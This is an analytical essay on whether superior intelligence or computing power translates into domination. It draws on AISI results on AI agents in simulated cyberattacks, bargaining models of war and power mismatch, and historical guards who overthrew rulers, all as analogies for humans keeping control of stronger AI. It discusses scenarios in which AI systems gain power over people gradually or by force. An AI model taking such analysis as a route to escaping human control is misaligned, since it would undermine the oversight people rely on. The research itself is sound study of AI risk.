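Outside games, the best-known evidence for the power of intelligence is our own species. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, although gorillas are much stronger.

1. Many animals could kill an unarmed person.
2. People nevertheless decide where these animals live and whether they survive.
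3. The difference that explains this is human intelligence.
4. Therefore greater intelligence can outweigh greater force, and something more intelligent than people might dominate them in turn.

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich dispute the third step. In *The Cultural Niche* (2011), they argue that individuals are not clever enough to work out how to live in most of the places where people live. People depend on tools and habits that earlier generations gradually improved, often without understanding why they worked. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships and 128 men to the Arctic. The ice trapped them near King William Island, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the region for centuries. Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik, but they did not know how to hunt seals through the ice, build snow houses or make the right clothes.

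Knowledge can also disappear while intelligence stays the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, and they went without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them the skills again.

The evidence on brain size also fits this account. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time its population was small and most of the world's large animals survived.

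Intelligence still matters in the cultural account, because it lets people accumulate a culture. Gorillas have had just as long to do so and have accumulated very little. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. People therefore seem to owe their position to an ability to copy and build on one another's discoveries. Reasoning alone would not have been enough, since even a brilliant person alone among gorillas would have no rifle or fence and would probably fare badly.

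This weakens the inference from gorillas to AI but doesn't refute it. If people did not become dominant through individual brilliance, a more brilliant machine might not become dominant either. But current language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the culture that Franklin's men lacked, though they have less access to skills that people pass on by demonstration.

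### Do the cleverest people rule?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate. He told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful.

Research on leaders partly supports him. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples in *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004) and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership. If both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is the better leader, or the more likely to lead, about 59% of the time. Doubling the computation gives about the same advantage in Connect Four.

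Very high intelligence may even count against a leader. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton (2017) studied 379 managers and found that colleagues' ratings of their leadership peaked at an IQ of around 120 and fell above that. One explanation is that people find it hard to accept a leader whose reasoning they can't understand.

Leaders are more intelligent than average. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer compared Swedish chief executives with other men using tests that the Swedish army once gave to nearly all young men. The median chief executive of a large company scored in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, but almost none of the men who scored that high ran a large company. Chief executives stood out more when the researchers also counted personality and height.

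LeCun is therefore right that the most intelligent people do not usually rule. But these studies compare people only with other people, and people's abilities differ far less from each other's than from a gorilla's. A weak relationship within that narrow range does not show that a much larger gap would matter as little.

Intelligence can also add to the power of whoever employs it. Physicists made the atomic bomb possible, but the American government decided how to use it, and the scientists had almost no control over that decision. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about seventy other scientists on the project signed a petition against bombing Japan without first offering it a chance to surrender. The petition apparently never reached President Truman.

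### What happens when both sides get more?

A gain in computation may help the defender as much as the attacker. Under Tullock's formula, doubling both sides' resources leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged, because only the ratio matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that real conflicts often work differently.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. If the country can afford to wall off only half the border, an attacker can go around the wall. Doubling the spending to close the gap therefore adds far more protection than the first half of the wall did. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans came through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have been better protected if France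 and Germany had both spent twice as much.

They found a similar pattern in a model of attacks on software. A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search equally hard, and each has a chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed. The chance that a particular flaw lets the attacker in is *p*(1 − *p*), so the attacker's overall chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

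| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When attacker and defender both search very little for flaws, the attacker rarely finds any. As both search more, the attacker starts to find flaws, and the defender still misses many. When both search a great deal, the defender finds nearly all the flaws first. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They doubt that missile defence would follow this pattern but think that defence against drone swarms might.

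The later, safer stage depends on the defender fixing flaws in time. Companies keep adding new code with new flaws, and many users are slow to install fixes. The move from 10 to 50 per cent could also come long before the move from 90 to 99. If attackers and defenders both get much better computers, a society might go through a dangerous period even if it would eventually be safer.

### Computation and simulated cyberattacks

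The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has measured how extra computation affects attackers. It gives AI agents simulated security challenges and counts how many they solve under different limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that each time the token budget doubled, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. The average run at the highest budget cost around $10, so most attackers could have afforded it.

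AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures such gains by estimating the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. For the most capable models, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased this length about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14.

Extra computation had different effects in other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared models on seven benchmarks. All ten models tested on 71 cyber tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On difficult mathematics, increasing the tokens from 1 million to 10 million raised success by about 12 percentage points on average. On a set of medical conversations, increasing them from 16,000 to 10 million added only about 0.3 points.

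AISI thinks that computation helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent that attacks a simulated network can see whether it got in, but one that gives medical advice gets no such signal. On a test of expert knowledge, McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger computation budget added about 15 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and about 8 when it was not.

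These results come from attacks on targets that do not improve their defenses when the attacker puts in more effort. AISI warned in April 2026 that its simulated networks lack some of the security features of real ones and are easier to attack. In May, it also reported that two recent models succeeded so often on its longest short-form tasks, even with the smaller budget, that it could no longer measure their limits precisely.

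There is less evidence about defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on both attacking and investigating attacks. Raising the spending limit for one model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge increased its success at attacking from 76 to 86 per cent. Raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score at investigating only from 73 to 74 per cent, although the best models scored above 90 per cent on the same investigations, so it had room to improve. But the two tests used different spending ranges, and investigating a past attack is only one part of defence. Finding and repairing flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument depends on, may improve with more computation much as attacking does.

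### When does computation become power?

A lead in computation lasts longer for some purposes than for others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses chess as an example. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer gives no further advantage against people, though it might still help against other chess programs. The paper proves that if a measure of performance has a ceiling, a party whose computation grows slowly eventually catches up in performance with one whose computation grows quickly. If there is no ceiling, the gap usually lasts, except where performance rises extraordinarily slowly with computation.

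The same improvement can look small or large, depending on whether one measures single steps or whole tasks. Suppose a program makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, and any mistake ruins the task. It completes a task of about 69 steps half the time. If its error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, its success on a single step rises only from 99 to 99.9 per cent, but it can now complete a task of about 693 steps half the time. A customer who hands over whole projects would notice the improvement, even though one who checks every step hardly would. Where only the best competitor wins anything, as in bidding for a single contract, even a tiny lead can be worth a great deal.

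A party with plenty of computation can still fail because it lacks information. By 1941 British codebreakers were regularly reading the German navy's Enigma messages, which helped convoys avoid submarines. In February 1942 the submarines in the Atlantic switched to a more complicated machine. Some of the best mathematicians in Britain, with the most advanced codebreaking machines of the time, could read almost none of their messages for the next ten months. They began reading the messages again after British sailors boarded a sinking submarine in the Mediterranean, where two of them drowned, and brought out its codebooks.

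A side with good information can still lose if it lacks the physical means to use it. In May 1941, decoded German messages gave the British commander on Crete detailed warning of an airborne invasion, including its likely date and main targets. But he had almost no aircraft, few heavy weapons and too few radios, and the Germans took the island in less than two weeks. Historians still argue about how well he used the warning.

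A party without physical means may be able to use somebody else's. The codebreakers commanded no ships, but admirals moved convoys on their advice. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes how this could go further, as people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that decide better than they do. It also gives the main objection, which is that people already own software far better than they are at particular tasks and generally haven't lost power to it. For example, Leela can beat a grandmaster without its queen, but Kaufman still controls the computer it runs on.

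Some processes also take time, however well planned. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of a Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it that December. Most of the months in between went to making doses, giving them to about 15,000 volunteers, and waiting to see how many fell ill compared with a similar number who received a placebo.

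## Is a large power gap unstable in itself, or only when the weaker side is in control?

The United States has about eight times as many people as Canada and far stronger armed forces, yet the last war across their border ended in 1815. A contest success function gives the stronger side's chance of winning a fight. Whether that side would gain by starting one also depends on what it would lose by fighting and how much it already has.

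### What each side could get by fighting

A party's disagreement point is what it would get if bargaining failed. For two states bargaining over territory, it is usually what each expects to get from a war. Suppose the territory is worth 1, the stronger side would win all of it with probability 0.8, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The stronger side's disagreement point is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the weaker side's is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

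These add up to only 0.8, because a war would waste 0.2. Any agreement that gives the stronger side between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both than fighting. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that such agreements exist under very broad conditions, even for states that care only about their own gains. Anyone who expects a power gap to end in war has to explain why the two sides fail to reach such an agreement.

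The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among such agreements in 1950. When value passes from one side to the other without loss, as it does here, his solution gives each side its disagreement point plus half of what they together save by not fighting. The shares are then 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the chances of winning. If the weaker side could raise the damage war does to the stronger side from 0.1 to 0.3, the stronger side's disagreement point would fall to 0.5 and the weaker side's share would rise to 0.3, even though its chance of winning would be no better.

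Branislav Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) separates the ability to inflict harm from the ability to bear it. A strong state can't always use all of its ability to do harm. During the Vietnam War, President Johnson's government ruled out bombing North Vietnam's irrigation works, although this might have hurt the North badly, because he feared drawing China into the war.

### When the stronger side gains by fighting

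The political scientist Robert Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, added what each side already holds. In his model two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory, and each can accept the other's proposal, refuse it or attack. If a state's chance of winning is *p*, its cost of fighting is *c* and its current share is *q*, it prefers war to its present position only when

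*p* − *c* > *q*

Powell calls such a state dissatisfied. He proved that at most one of the two can be dissatisfied at a time, as long as both agree on *p* and neither likes risk for its own sake.

Suppose the stronger of the same two sides holds only 0.3 of the territory and the weaker controls the other 0.7. The stronger side is dissatisfied because it expects 0.7 from a war, and it would be content only if its cost of fighting were above 0.5. If both sides know all this, the weaker one gives up enough land to bring its rival's share to 0.7. It keeps 0.3, which is better than the 0.1 it could expect from fighting. This avoids war, but the weaker side loses more than half of what it controlled.

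In this model, the stronger side can't successfully demand more than 0.7, because once it can have 0.7 without fighting, it no longer gains by attacking, and the weaker side knows that. The stronger side could do better by seizing land first and leaving the weaker side to decide whether to fight. The weaker side would not fight as long as it still had at least 0.1, so the stronger side could take as much as 0.9. Powell notes that Fearon had analysed a situation of this second kind.

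In the next table, the power gap and the costs stay fixed, and only what each side holds changes. The stronger side always expects 0.7 from a war, and the weaker side 0.1.

| Stronger side's share | Weaker side's share | Who would gain by fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | The stronger side |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | The stronger side |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Neither |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | The weaker side |

In Powell's model, instability comes from a mismatch between each side's power and its share of the territory, not from the power gap itself. The mismatch is most obvious when the weaker side is in control, but the stronger side can be dissatisfied even when it already holds most of the territory, and the weaker side can have a reason to fight if the stronger takes nearly everything. A wide power gap does allow a bigger mismatch. Between equals, the difference between a side's chance of winning and its share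 can't exceed 0.5, but it is 0.9 when a side with a 95 per cent chance of winning holds 5 per cent of the territory.

Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, also identify a mismatch between political and military power as a key driver of war. Political power determines what a side can secure without fighting, and military power determines what it can take by force. A war can change either, so the players in their model also consider how it would affect their position afterwards.

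One premise of the second claim is that the stronger side has aims it could serve better by taking control itself. The condition *p* − *c* > *q* makes this premise more exact and shows where it can fail. Soldiers who could overthrow their ruler may expect a ruinous civil war if they try (a high *c*), or may already receive much of what they want (a high *q*). And if they don't value what the ruler controls, they would not fight for it, whatever the values of *p*, *c* and *q*.

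### How uncertainty leads to war

So far each side has known the other's cost of fighting. Powell then assumed that each side knows only its own cost and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The satisfied side now has to guess how much land the other will accept. If it offers more, it lowers the risk of war but keeps less land.

Suppose the stronger side again has a 0.8 chance of winning and holds 0.3, and the weaker side's own cost of fighting is 0.4. If the weaker side offers to raise its rival's share to *x*, the rival attacks when 0.8 − *c* is more than *x*, which has a probability of 0.8 − *x*. The weaker side does best by offering

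*x* = *p* − (1 − *c*₂)/2

where *c*₂ is its own cost. Here that comes to 0.5, which leaves a 30 per cent chance of war. The weaker side expects 0.29 from this offer. It would expect 0.25 if it gave up nothing, and 0.2 if it gave up enough to be safe, so it is better off running some risk.

Powell averaged over all the costs that the satisfied side might have. If the mismatch is *d*, meaning the difference between *p* and *q*, the chance of war is *d* − *d*² for mismatches up to a half:

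| Mismatch | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 21% |
| 0.5 or more | 25% |

The chance stops rising at 25 per cent because, when the mismatch is that large, the satisfied side always gives some ground, and its own cost of fighting determines how much risk it runs. The 25 per cent figure comes from Powell's assumption about the range of costs, but he showed that the zero at the top holds whatever the two sides believe about each other's costs, provided neither is fond of risk.

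This result fits neither side of an old debate about whether equal or unequal power keeps the peace. One school favors inequality, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to resist. The other favors equality, because it restrains both sides' demands. Powell pointed out that as a state grows weaker, it becomes more likely to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more. In his model, these effects balance so that war is least likely when each side's share matches its power, which means equal power is safest only if the two sides also hold equal shares.

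### When power is about to shift

Powell's 1996 model keeps each side's power fixed. If one side's power is instead growing, war can break out even though both sides know everything about each other, because the growing side cannot bind itself to today's terms, and the other side knows it. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

In a simple example, two equally strong sides divide a pie worth 1 each year. Both value next year's pie at 0.9 of this year's, so all the pies, now and in the future, are together worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A war would permanently shrink the yearly pie by a tenth and give the winner all that remained. Each side has an even chance of winning, so a side that fights now would get an average of 0.45 a year, worth 4.5 in total.

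Now suppose that one side will be much stronger by next year and could then secure 0.8 a year by fighting. From then on it will leave its rival at most 0.2 a year. The most the rising side can offer for peace this year is the whole pie, which is worth 1. The 0.2 a year that follows is worth 2 next year, or 1.8 today. The declining side therefore gets 4.5 from fighting but at most 2.8 from peace, so it fights.

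Both sides would do better with a permanent equal split, worth 5 to each, than with war, from which each expects 4.5. But the rising side could secure 8 by fighting next year, so it would not keep to a deal worth 5, and the other side would not believe a promise to keep it.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails if one side's power, measured by what it could secure through fighting, grows by more in a single period than the two sides together would save by not fighting. In the example, they would save 1, while the rising side's power grows by 2.7, from 4.5 to 7.2 in today's terms (0.9 × 8).

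The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. If the rising side takes longer to reach its full strength, growing by equal steps each year, it can hand over the whole pie for several years first:

| Years until the shift is complete | Most the declining side can get in peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | War |
| 2 | 3.5 | War |
| 3 | 4.2 | War |
| 4 | 4.8 | Peace is possible |

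The declining side, which need not be the weaker one, attacks before a mismatch exists so that it won't be at the mercy of a stronger party later. A controller who expects to become weaker than its subordinate has the same motive to act early, while it still has a good chance of winning.

In the spring of 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, argued that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. This is hard to verify because a government that wants to conquer its neighbours also has good reason to say it is defending itself.

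Uncertainty and commitment problems explain the same crisis differently. Powell argues that as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939, it became less willing to meet them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish for land in the east that he did not "see any way of accommodating him". If Britain and France had gone to war because they did not know what would satisfy Hitler, better information should have made peace more likely.

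Long civil wars are also hard to explain by uncertainty. Powell cites Fearon's count of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After several years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength. But rebels who accept a peace deal normally have to disarm, and the government may then no longer need to honor the deal.

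### Losing control a slice at a time

Territory often helps its owner win the next war, so giving some up can also shift power. A side that makes one concession may have to make another from a weaker position. James Fearon studied this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997). As Powell explains, Fearon found that the threatened side never fights if each small loss of territory causes only a small loss of power, because the other side always limits what it takes just enough to keep war from being worthwhile.

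For example, suppose two sides begin with half the land each, a side's chance of winning a war always equals its share of the land, and the discount factor is again 0.9. A war would cost the defender a one-off sum of 1, a tenth of what all the land is worth. By Fearon's formula, the other side can take 1 per cent of the land every year for forty years, leaving the defender with a tenth, without the defender gaining by going to war. A war would then cost the defender as much as it could expect to win, so the other side can take the rest at once.

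In this example, each side's share always equals its chance of winning, so there is never a mismatch. The defender loses because its rival can act first, as when the stronger side seizes land and dares the weaker to respond. Control can also pass completely from one side to the other in this way without a war or even a dramatic year.

The result changes if some piece of land is especially valuable in war, such as a mountain pass. Giving it up would cause a sudden drop in power, so the defender may fight to keep it. Powell calculated that if war destroys a tenth of what the sides are fighting over, the defender is certain to fight only if giving up the land would lower its chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. Czechoslovakia gave up more than that in 1938, when it handed Germany its mountainous borderlands and most of its fortifications there under the Munich agreement. Less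 than six months later, the Germans occupied Prague without a battle.

The right to command may look indivisible, since only one person can sit on a throne. Fearon had listed indivisible prizes as a separate cause of war, but Powell concluded that they are another commitment problem. He replied that two sides could draw lots for a prize they can't divide. If one side would win a war for the throne eight times in ten, a lottery with the same odds would give both sides the same chances without the destruction. They don't do this because nobody can stop the loser of the lottery from fighting anyway.

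### Wars without a mismatch

Besides mismatch, an advantage to whoever attacks first can make an arrangement unstable, even in models of this kind. Suppose two equal sides share a territory equally, war would destroy a tenth of it, and each side would win 60 per cent of the time if it struck first. By striking first, either side can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the territory. No division can give both sides 0.54, so at least one always prefers to attack. Powell treats this too as a rapid shift in power, because a side that doesn't attack gives its rival the chance to do so.

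The cost of staying armed can have a similar effect. Suppose two equal sides split a territory that yields 1 a year, and each must spend 0.1 a year on its army to deter the other, which leaves it 0.4. If a war would destroy a tenth of the territory's yield and the winner could then disband its army, an even chance of winning is worth 0.45 a year. A side might therefore attack a rival it could have kept deterring. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower did not choose war, and the two countries kept paying for deterrence until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

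Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) model two countries that arm and then choose between war and a settlement. War ends the need to arm but also ends their trade. They find that larger gains from trade can make peace more stable, though possibly only when the countries' resources are unequal enough.

Leaders may also want a war that would leave their country worse off. Suppose a strong country has 0.8 of a territory and would keep only 0.72 on average after a war. The group in office takes nine tenths of whatever the country has, and the rest of the country gets the other tenth. If the group has an even chance of staying in office under peace, it expects 0.4. If winning the war would raise that chance to 80 per cent, it expects about 0.53 from fighting. Powell counts this as a commitment problem. The rest of the country would gain by promising the group a safe share in return for peace, but cannot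 guarantee that whoever took office next would keep the promise.

A good match between shares and power removes one motive for war, but these cases show that an arrangement can still fail if the technology favours surprise, if deterrence is very expensive, or if the people who decide on war are not the ones who would suffer from it.

### Tests of the mismatch idea

Before Powell's article, researchers had mostly compared how often equal and unequal pairs of states fought. Powell lists their conflicting results. Siverson and Tennefoss found that equal power was more peaceful, while Kim and Moul each found that unequal power was. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equal power was more peaceful in the nineteenth century and unequal power in the twentieth. Maoz found no significant relationship between the distribution of power and war, and Mansfield found that war was least likely when power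 was either very equal or very unequal.

Powell suggested that the studies conflict partly because they left out how much each state already had. A very unequal pair may be safe if the stronger state already holds a large share, but dangerous if it holds a small one. A study that measures only power groups these pairs together, so its result depends on how many of each kind there were in the period it covers.

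In *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008), William Reed, David Clark, Timothy Nordstrom and Wonjae Hwang tested whether the effect of relative power on conflict between two states depended on how the two divided the benefits. If Powell is right, conflict should be most likely when a state has much of the power and few of the benefits. Their results did not consistently show this.

The problem may have been the measure of power. Most such studies use a ratio based on six figures for each state: military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. This ratio predicts how disputes end only slightly better than guessing. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) used machine learning to build a new measure from the same figures, trained on how past disputes had ended. Its improvement over guessing was roughly ten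 times as large.

Carroll and Kenkel repeated the 2008 analysis with the new measure and reached a different conclusion. Conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. They also replaced the old ratio with the new measure in 18 other studies, which usually improved the fit. This makes it less likely that the measure just happened to suit one theory.

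This is the most direct evidence that mismatch matters more than the gap itself, but it has two weaknesses. The new measure is estimated only from disputes that took place, and states that chose to quarrel may differ from those that settled quietly. The benefits are also hard to measure. Researchers have no agreed figure for how much of what it wants a state already has, so they have to use stand-ins. Dory, in *State Behaviors Toward International Organizations and Status Quo Evaluations*, complains that scholars measure satisfaction poorly because they define it poorly. Using his own measure, based on how states deal with international organisations, he also found that satisfaction affects whether states start conflicts.

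### Does a dominant state provoke others to combine?

With more than two states, the others may combine against the strongest. Kenneth Waltz made this the centre of his *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that weaker states cannot be sure how a dominant one will use its power, so they build up their own strength or form alliances until they restore a balance. He thought a large gap was unstable even if the dominant state behaved well, because its intentions might change. After the Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal, he predicted that others would eventually balance against it and called a world with one great power the least durable kind.

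William Wohlforth disagreed in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that the American lead was too great for any likely coalition to match, so challenging it made no sense, and that other states had less reason to compete for first place. Geography also favoured stability, because Russia, China, Japan and Germany are close to one another and far from the United States. If one of them armed against America, its neighbours would probably feel threatened first.

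If all the other states act together, they can outweigh a strongest state that has 40 per cent of the world's power, but not one that has 60 per cent. Balancing against the strongest state therefore works best before the gap becomes very large, which is also when each weaker state still has some hope that the others will take on the burden.

No alliance has formed against the United States on the scale of those that defeated Napoleon and Hitler. Russia and China have drawn closer, but the American lead has shrunk mainly because China's economy grew. Waltz's supporters can count China's military build-up as balancing, since balancing in his theory includes a state building up its own strength. But most large countries try to grow richer whether or not they have a dominant rival, so China's growth is weak evidence about the effect of the power gap.

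Most of the evidence for balancing had come from modern Europe, where no state ever conquered all the rest. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth and eight colleagues presented eight case studies of other systems of states, covering more than 2,000 years. They found both long-lasting balances and cases in which one state overcame the others, and concluded that there was no general tendency towards balance.

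In the third century BC, for example, seven large states competed in China, and six of them had good reason to unite against the seventh, Qin, as it grew. They formed alliances several times, but Qin broke these up with bribes and separate deals, and it conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC. Revolts inside the empire, not foreign rivals, brought down the Qin dynasty within fifteen years.

Dominant states don't last forever either. Assyria dominated the Near East for more than a century before the Babylonians and Medes joined forces and destroyed its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BC. Eight systems are too few to reliably estimate the yearly chance of such a collapse, especially as the researchers chose them for what they could teach about balancing. But they are enough to reject the idea that a wide power gap between states reliably corrects itself.

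### Is the danger greatest near equality?

A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that the danger comes when a rising state catches up with the leading one. The leading state has arranged the world to suit itself, and the rising state, which had little say in it, has to accept this while it is weak. Tom Barber, summarizing the theory for E-International Relations, notes that it reverses the balance-of-power argument by linking equality with war and inequality with peace. In the theory, equality is dangerous only if the rising state is also dissatisfied.

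Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the argument in *The War Ledger* (1980). Among the leading contenders for power, they found ten cases in which one state was overtaking another, and five of these ended in war. None of the ten cases without overtaking ended in war. The difference is large, but it is based on only a handful of wars, and the two world wars strongly influence any count of this kind.

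Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) made the idea famous. He counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics have questioned his choice of cases and how he decided which power was rising and which was ruling. For example, he counts Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, although by Angus Maddison's estimates Japan's output was then about a fifth of America's.

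Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 looks more like a commitment problem. That summer the United States, which had supplied most of Japan's oil, cut it off, and Japanese planners expected their stocks to last about two years. The Americans had also begun to build an enormous fleet. Japan's leaders attacked when they did because they expected to be weaker later. Their chances were already poor, and they were counting on the Americans to tire of the war.

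Allison's total also lacks a comparison with pairs of great powers in which neither was overtaking the other. Great powers fought one another frequently in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so many pairs from that time would have gone to war whether or not one was overtaking the other. Three of his four peaceful cases fall in the twentieth century or later, and two of those involve states that had nuclear weapons. His rate of 12 wars in 16 cases over five centuries is therefore a poor guide to the chance of war today.

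The rise of the United States past Britain, the remaining peaceful case from the twentieth century, went much as Powell's model would predict when the satisfied side knows what it faces. American output had overtaken Britain's well before 1900. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America, and in 1903 a tribunal settled the Alaskan border mostly in America's favour, with the British member voting against Canada's claim. Britain's influence in the region fell to match its power there without a war.

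Overtaking and mismatch often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. A state's power can grow faster than others revise the treaties, borders and privileges set when it was weaker. By the time it is as powerful as the leading state, it may still have much less than half the benefits. The two theories make different predictions if the rising state keeps growing and nobody changes the terms. Organski would expect the danger to pass as the new leader pulls far ahead, while Powell would expect it to last as long as the mismatch does. Carroll and Kenkel find that conflict is most likely when the state with fewer benefits is much stronger than the other, rather than equal to it, which favours Powell.

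## How long have weaker rulers kept control of stronger subordinates?

A ruler whose soldiers could remove him is an extreme case of mismatch, because he has the authority and they have most of the force. Nearly every government with an army is in this position, and the table lists some well-known cases. Most of the starting dates are approximate, since subordinates usually become the stronger party gradually.

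| Weaker controller | Stronger subordinates | Period | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman emperors | Praetorian Guard | 27 BC–AD 312 | 338 | The guard killed several emperors, and an emperor abolished it |
| Frankish kings | Mayors of the palace | 613–687 | 74 | The mayors ruled through the kings, then took the throne |
| Abbasid caliphs | Turkish guards | 833–861 | 28 | The guards killed a caliph and controlled his successors |
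| Japanese court | Warrior clans | c. 940–1185 | about 245 | The warriors took power but kept the emperor |
| Sultans of Egypt | Mamluks | 1240–1250 | 10 | The mamluks killed the sultan and took the throne |
| Ottoman sultans | Janissaries | c. 1380–1826 | about 450 | The janissaries deposed several sultans, and a sultan destroyed them |
| British rulers of India | Indian soldiers | 1757–1947 | 190 | The British put down a great mutiny and left 90 years later |
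| British state | East India Company's army | 1773–1858 | 85 | The state took over the army |
| United States government | Armed forces | 1789–today | 237 | No coup |

### Guards who could kill their rulers

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, kept a permanent bodyguard near Rome, later known as the Praetorian Guard. It probably had about ten thousand men, and he paid them two or three times as much as ordinary soldiers. Its members killed Caligula in AD 41, Galba in 69 and Pertinax in 193. After killing Pertinax, they auctioned the throne to a senator, Didius Julianus, who promised each man 25,000 sesterces. The armies on the frontiers refused to accept Julianus, and he reigned for only about nine weeks. One of their commanders, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome, tricked the guardsmen into parading without weapons, and dismissed them all.

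The guard was therefore stronger than the emperor inside the palace but weaker than the frontier armies. It could end a reign, but it couldn't keep its own candidate on the throne if those armies objected. It didn't try to govern, because it wanted another emperor who would pay it. One of its commanders, Macrinus, did arrange the murder of the emperor Caracalla in 217 and take his place, but he was overthrown and killed the next year. Constantine defeated the guard in battle in 312 and disbanded it, and emperors ruled from Constantinople for another eleven centuries.

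Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer, studied how long emperors lasted in *Statistical reliability analysis for a most dangerous occupation* (2019). Of 69 rulers from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, 43 died violently, or about one every ten years. Saleh treated each reign like a machine part that might fail and fitted a curve to the time before a violent death. The formula for his curve gives these yearly risks:

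| Year of reign | Chance of a violent death in that year |
|---|---|
| 1st | 16% |
| 2nd | 9% |
| 8th | 4% |
| 15th | 14% |
| 21st | 4% |

*Time-to-death of Roman emperors followed distinct pattern* (2019) explains that engineers see a similar pattern in machines, where badly made parts fail early and others wear out late. The late rise in the emperors' risk is less certain than the early fall, because few of them reigned that long. In *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2021), Ramos, Costa and colleagues fitted a different curve to the same reigns. Their curve also shows a jump in risk, after 13 years, but the risk falls steadily before and after the jump. They estimated that about a quarter of the emperors would never have died violently, however long they had reigned.

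These figures overstate the danger from stronger subordinates, because Saleh counted suicides and deaths in battle against foreign enemies as violent deaths. According to Georgia Tech (2020), Saleh thought the root of the problem was individual ambition rather than the legions or the system of government. Reign lengths can't show whether this is right, since either ambitious men or a badly designed system could produce the same pattern. Ramos and colleagues found that emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than others, which suggests that personality wasn't the only factor.

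The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled much of the Islamic world from Iraq, lost control of their guards much faster. Al-Mu'tasim, who became caliph in 833, built his army around Turkish soldiers, many of whom he had bought as slaves, and moved his capital to Samarra to house them. In 861 Turkish guards murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Four more caliphs ruled over the next nine years, and the soldiers removed at least three of them.

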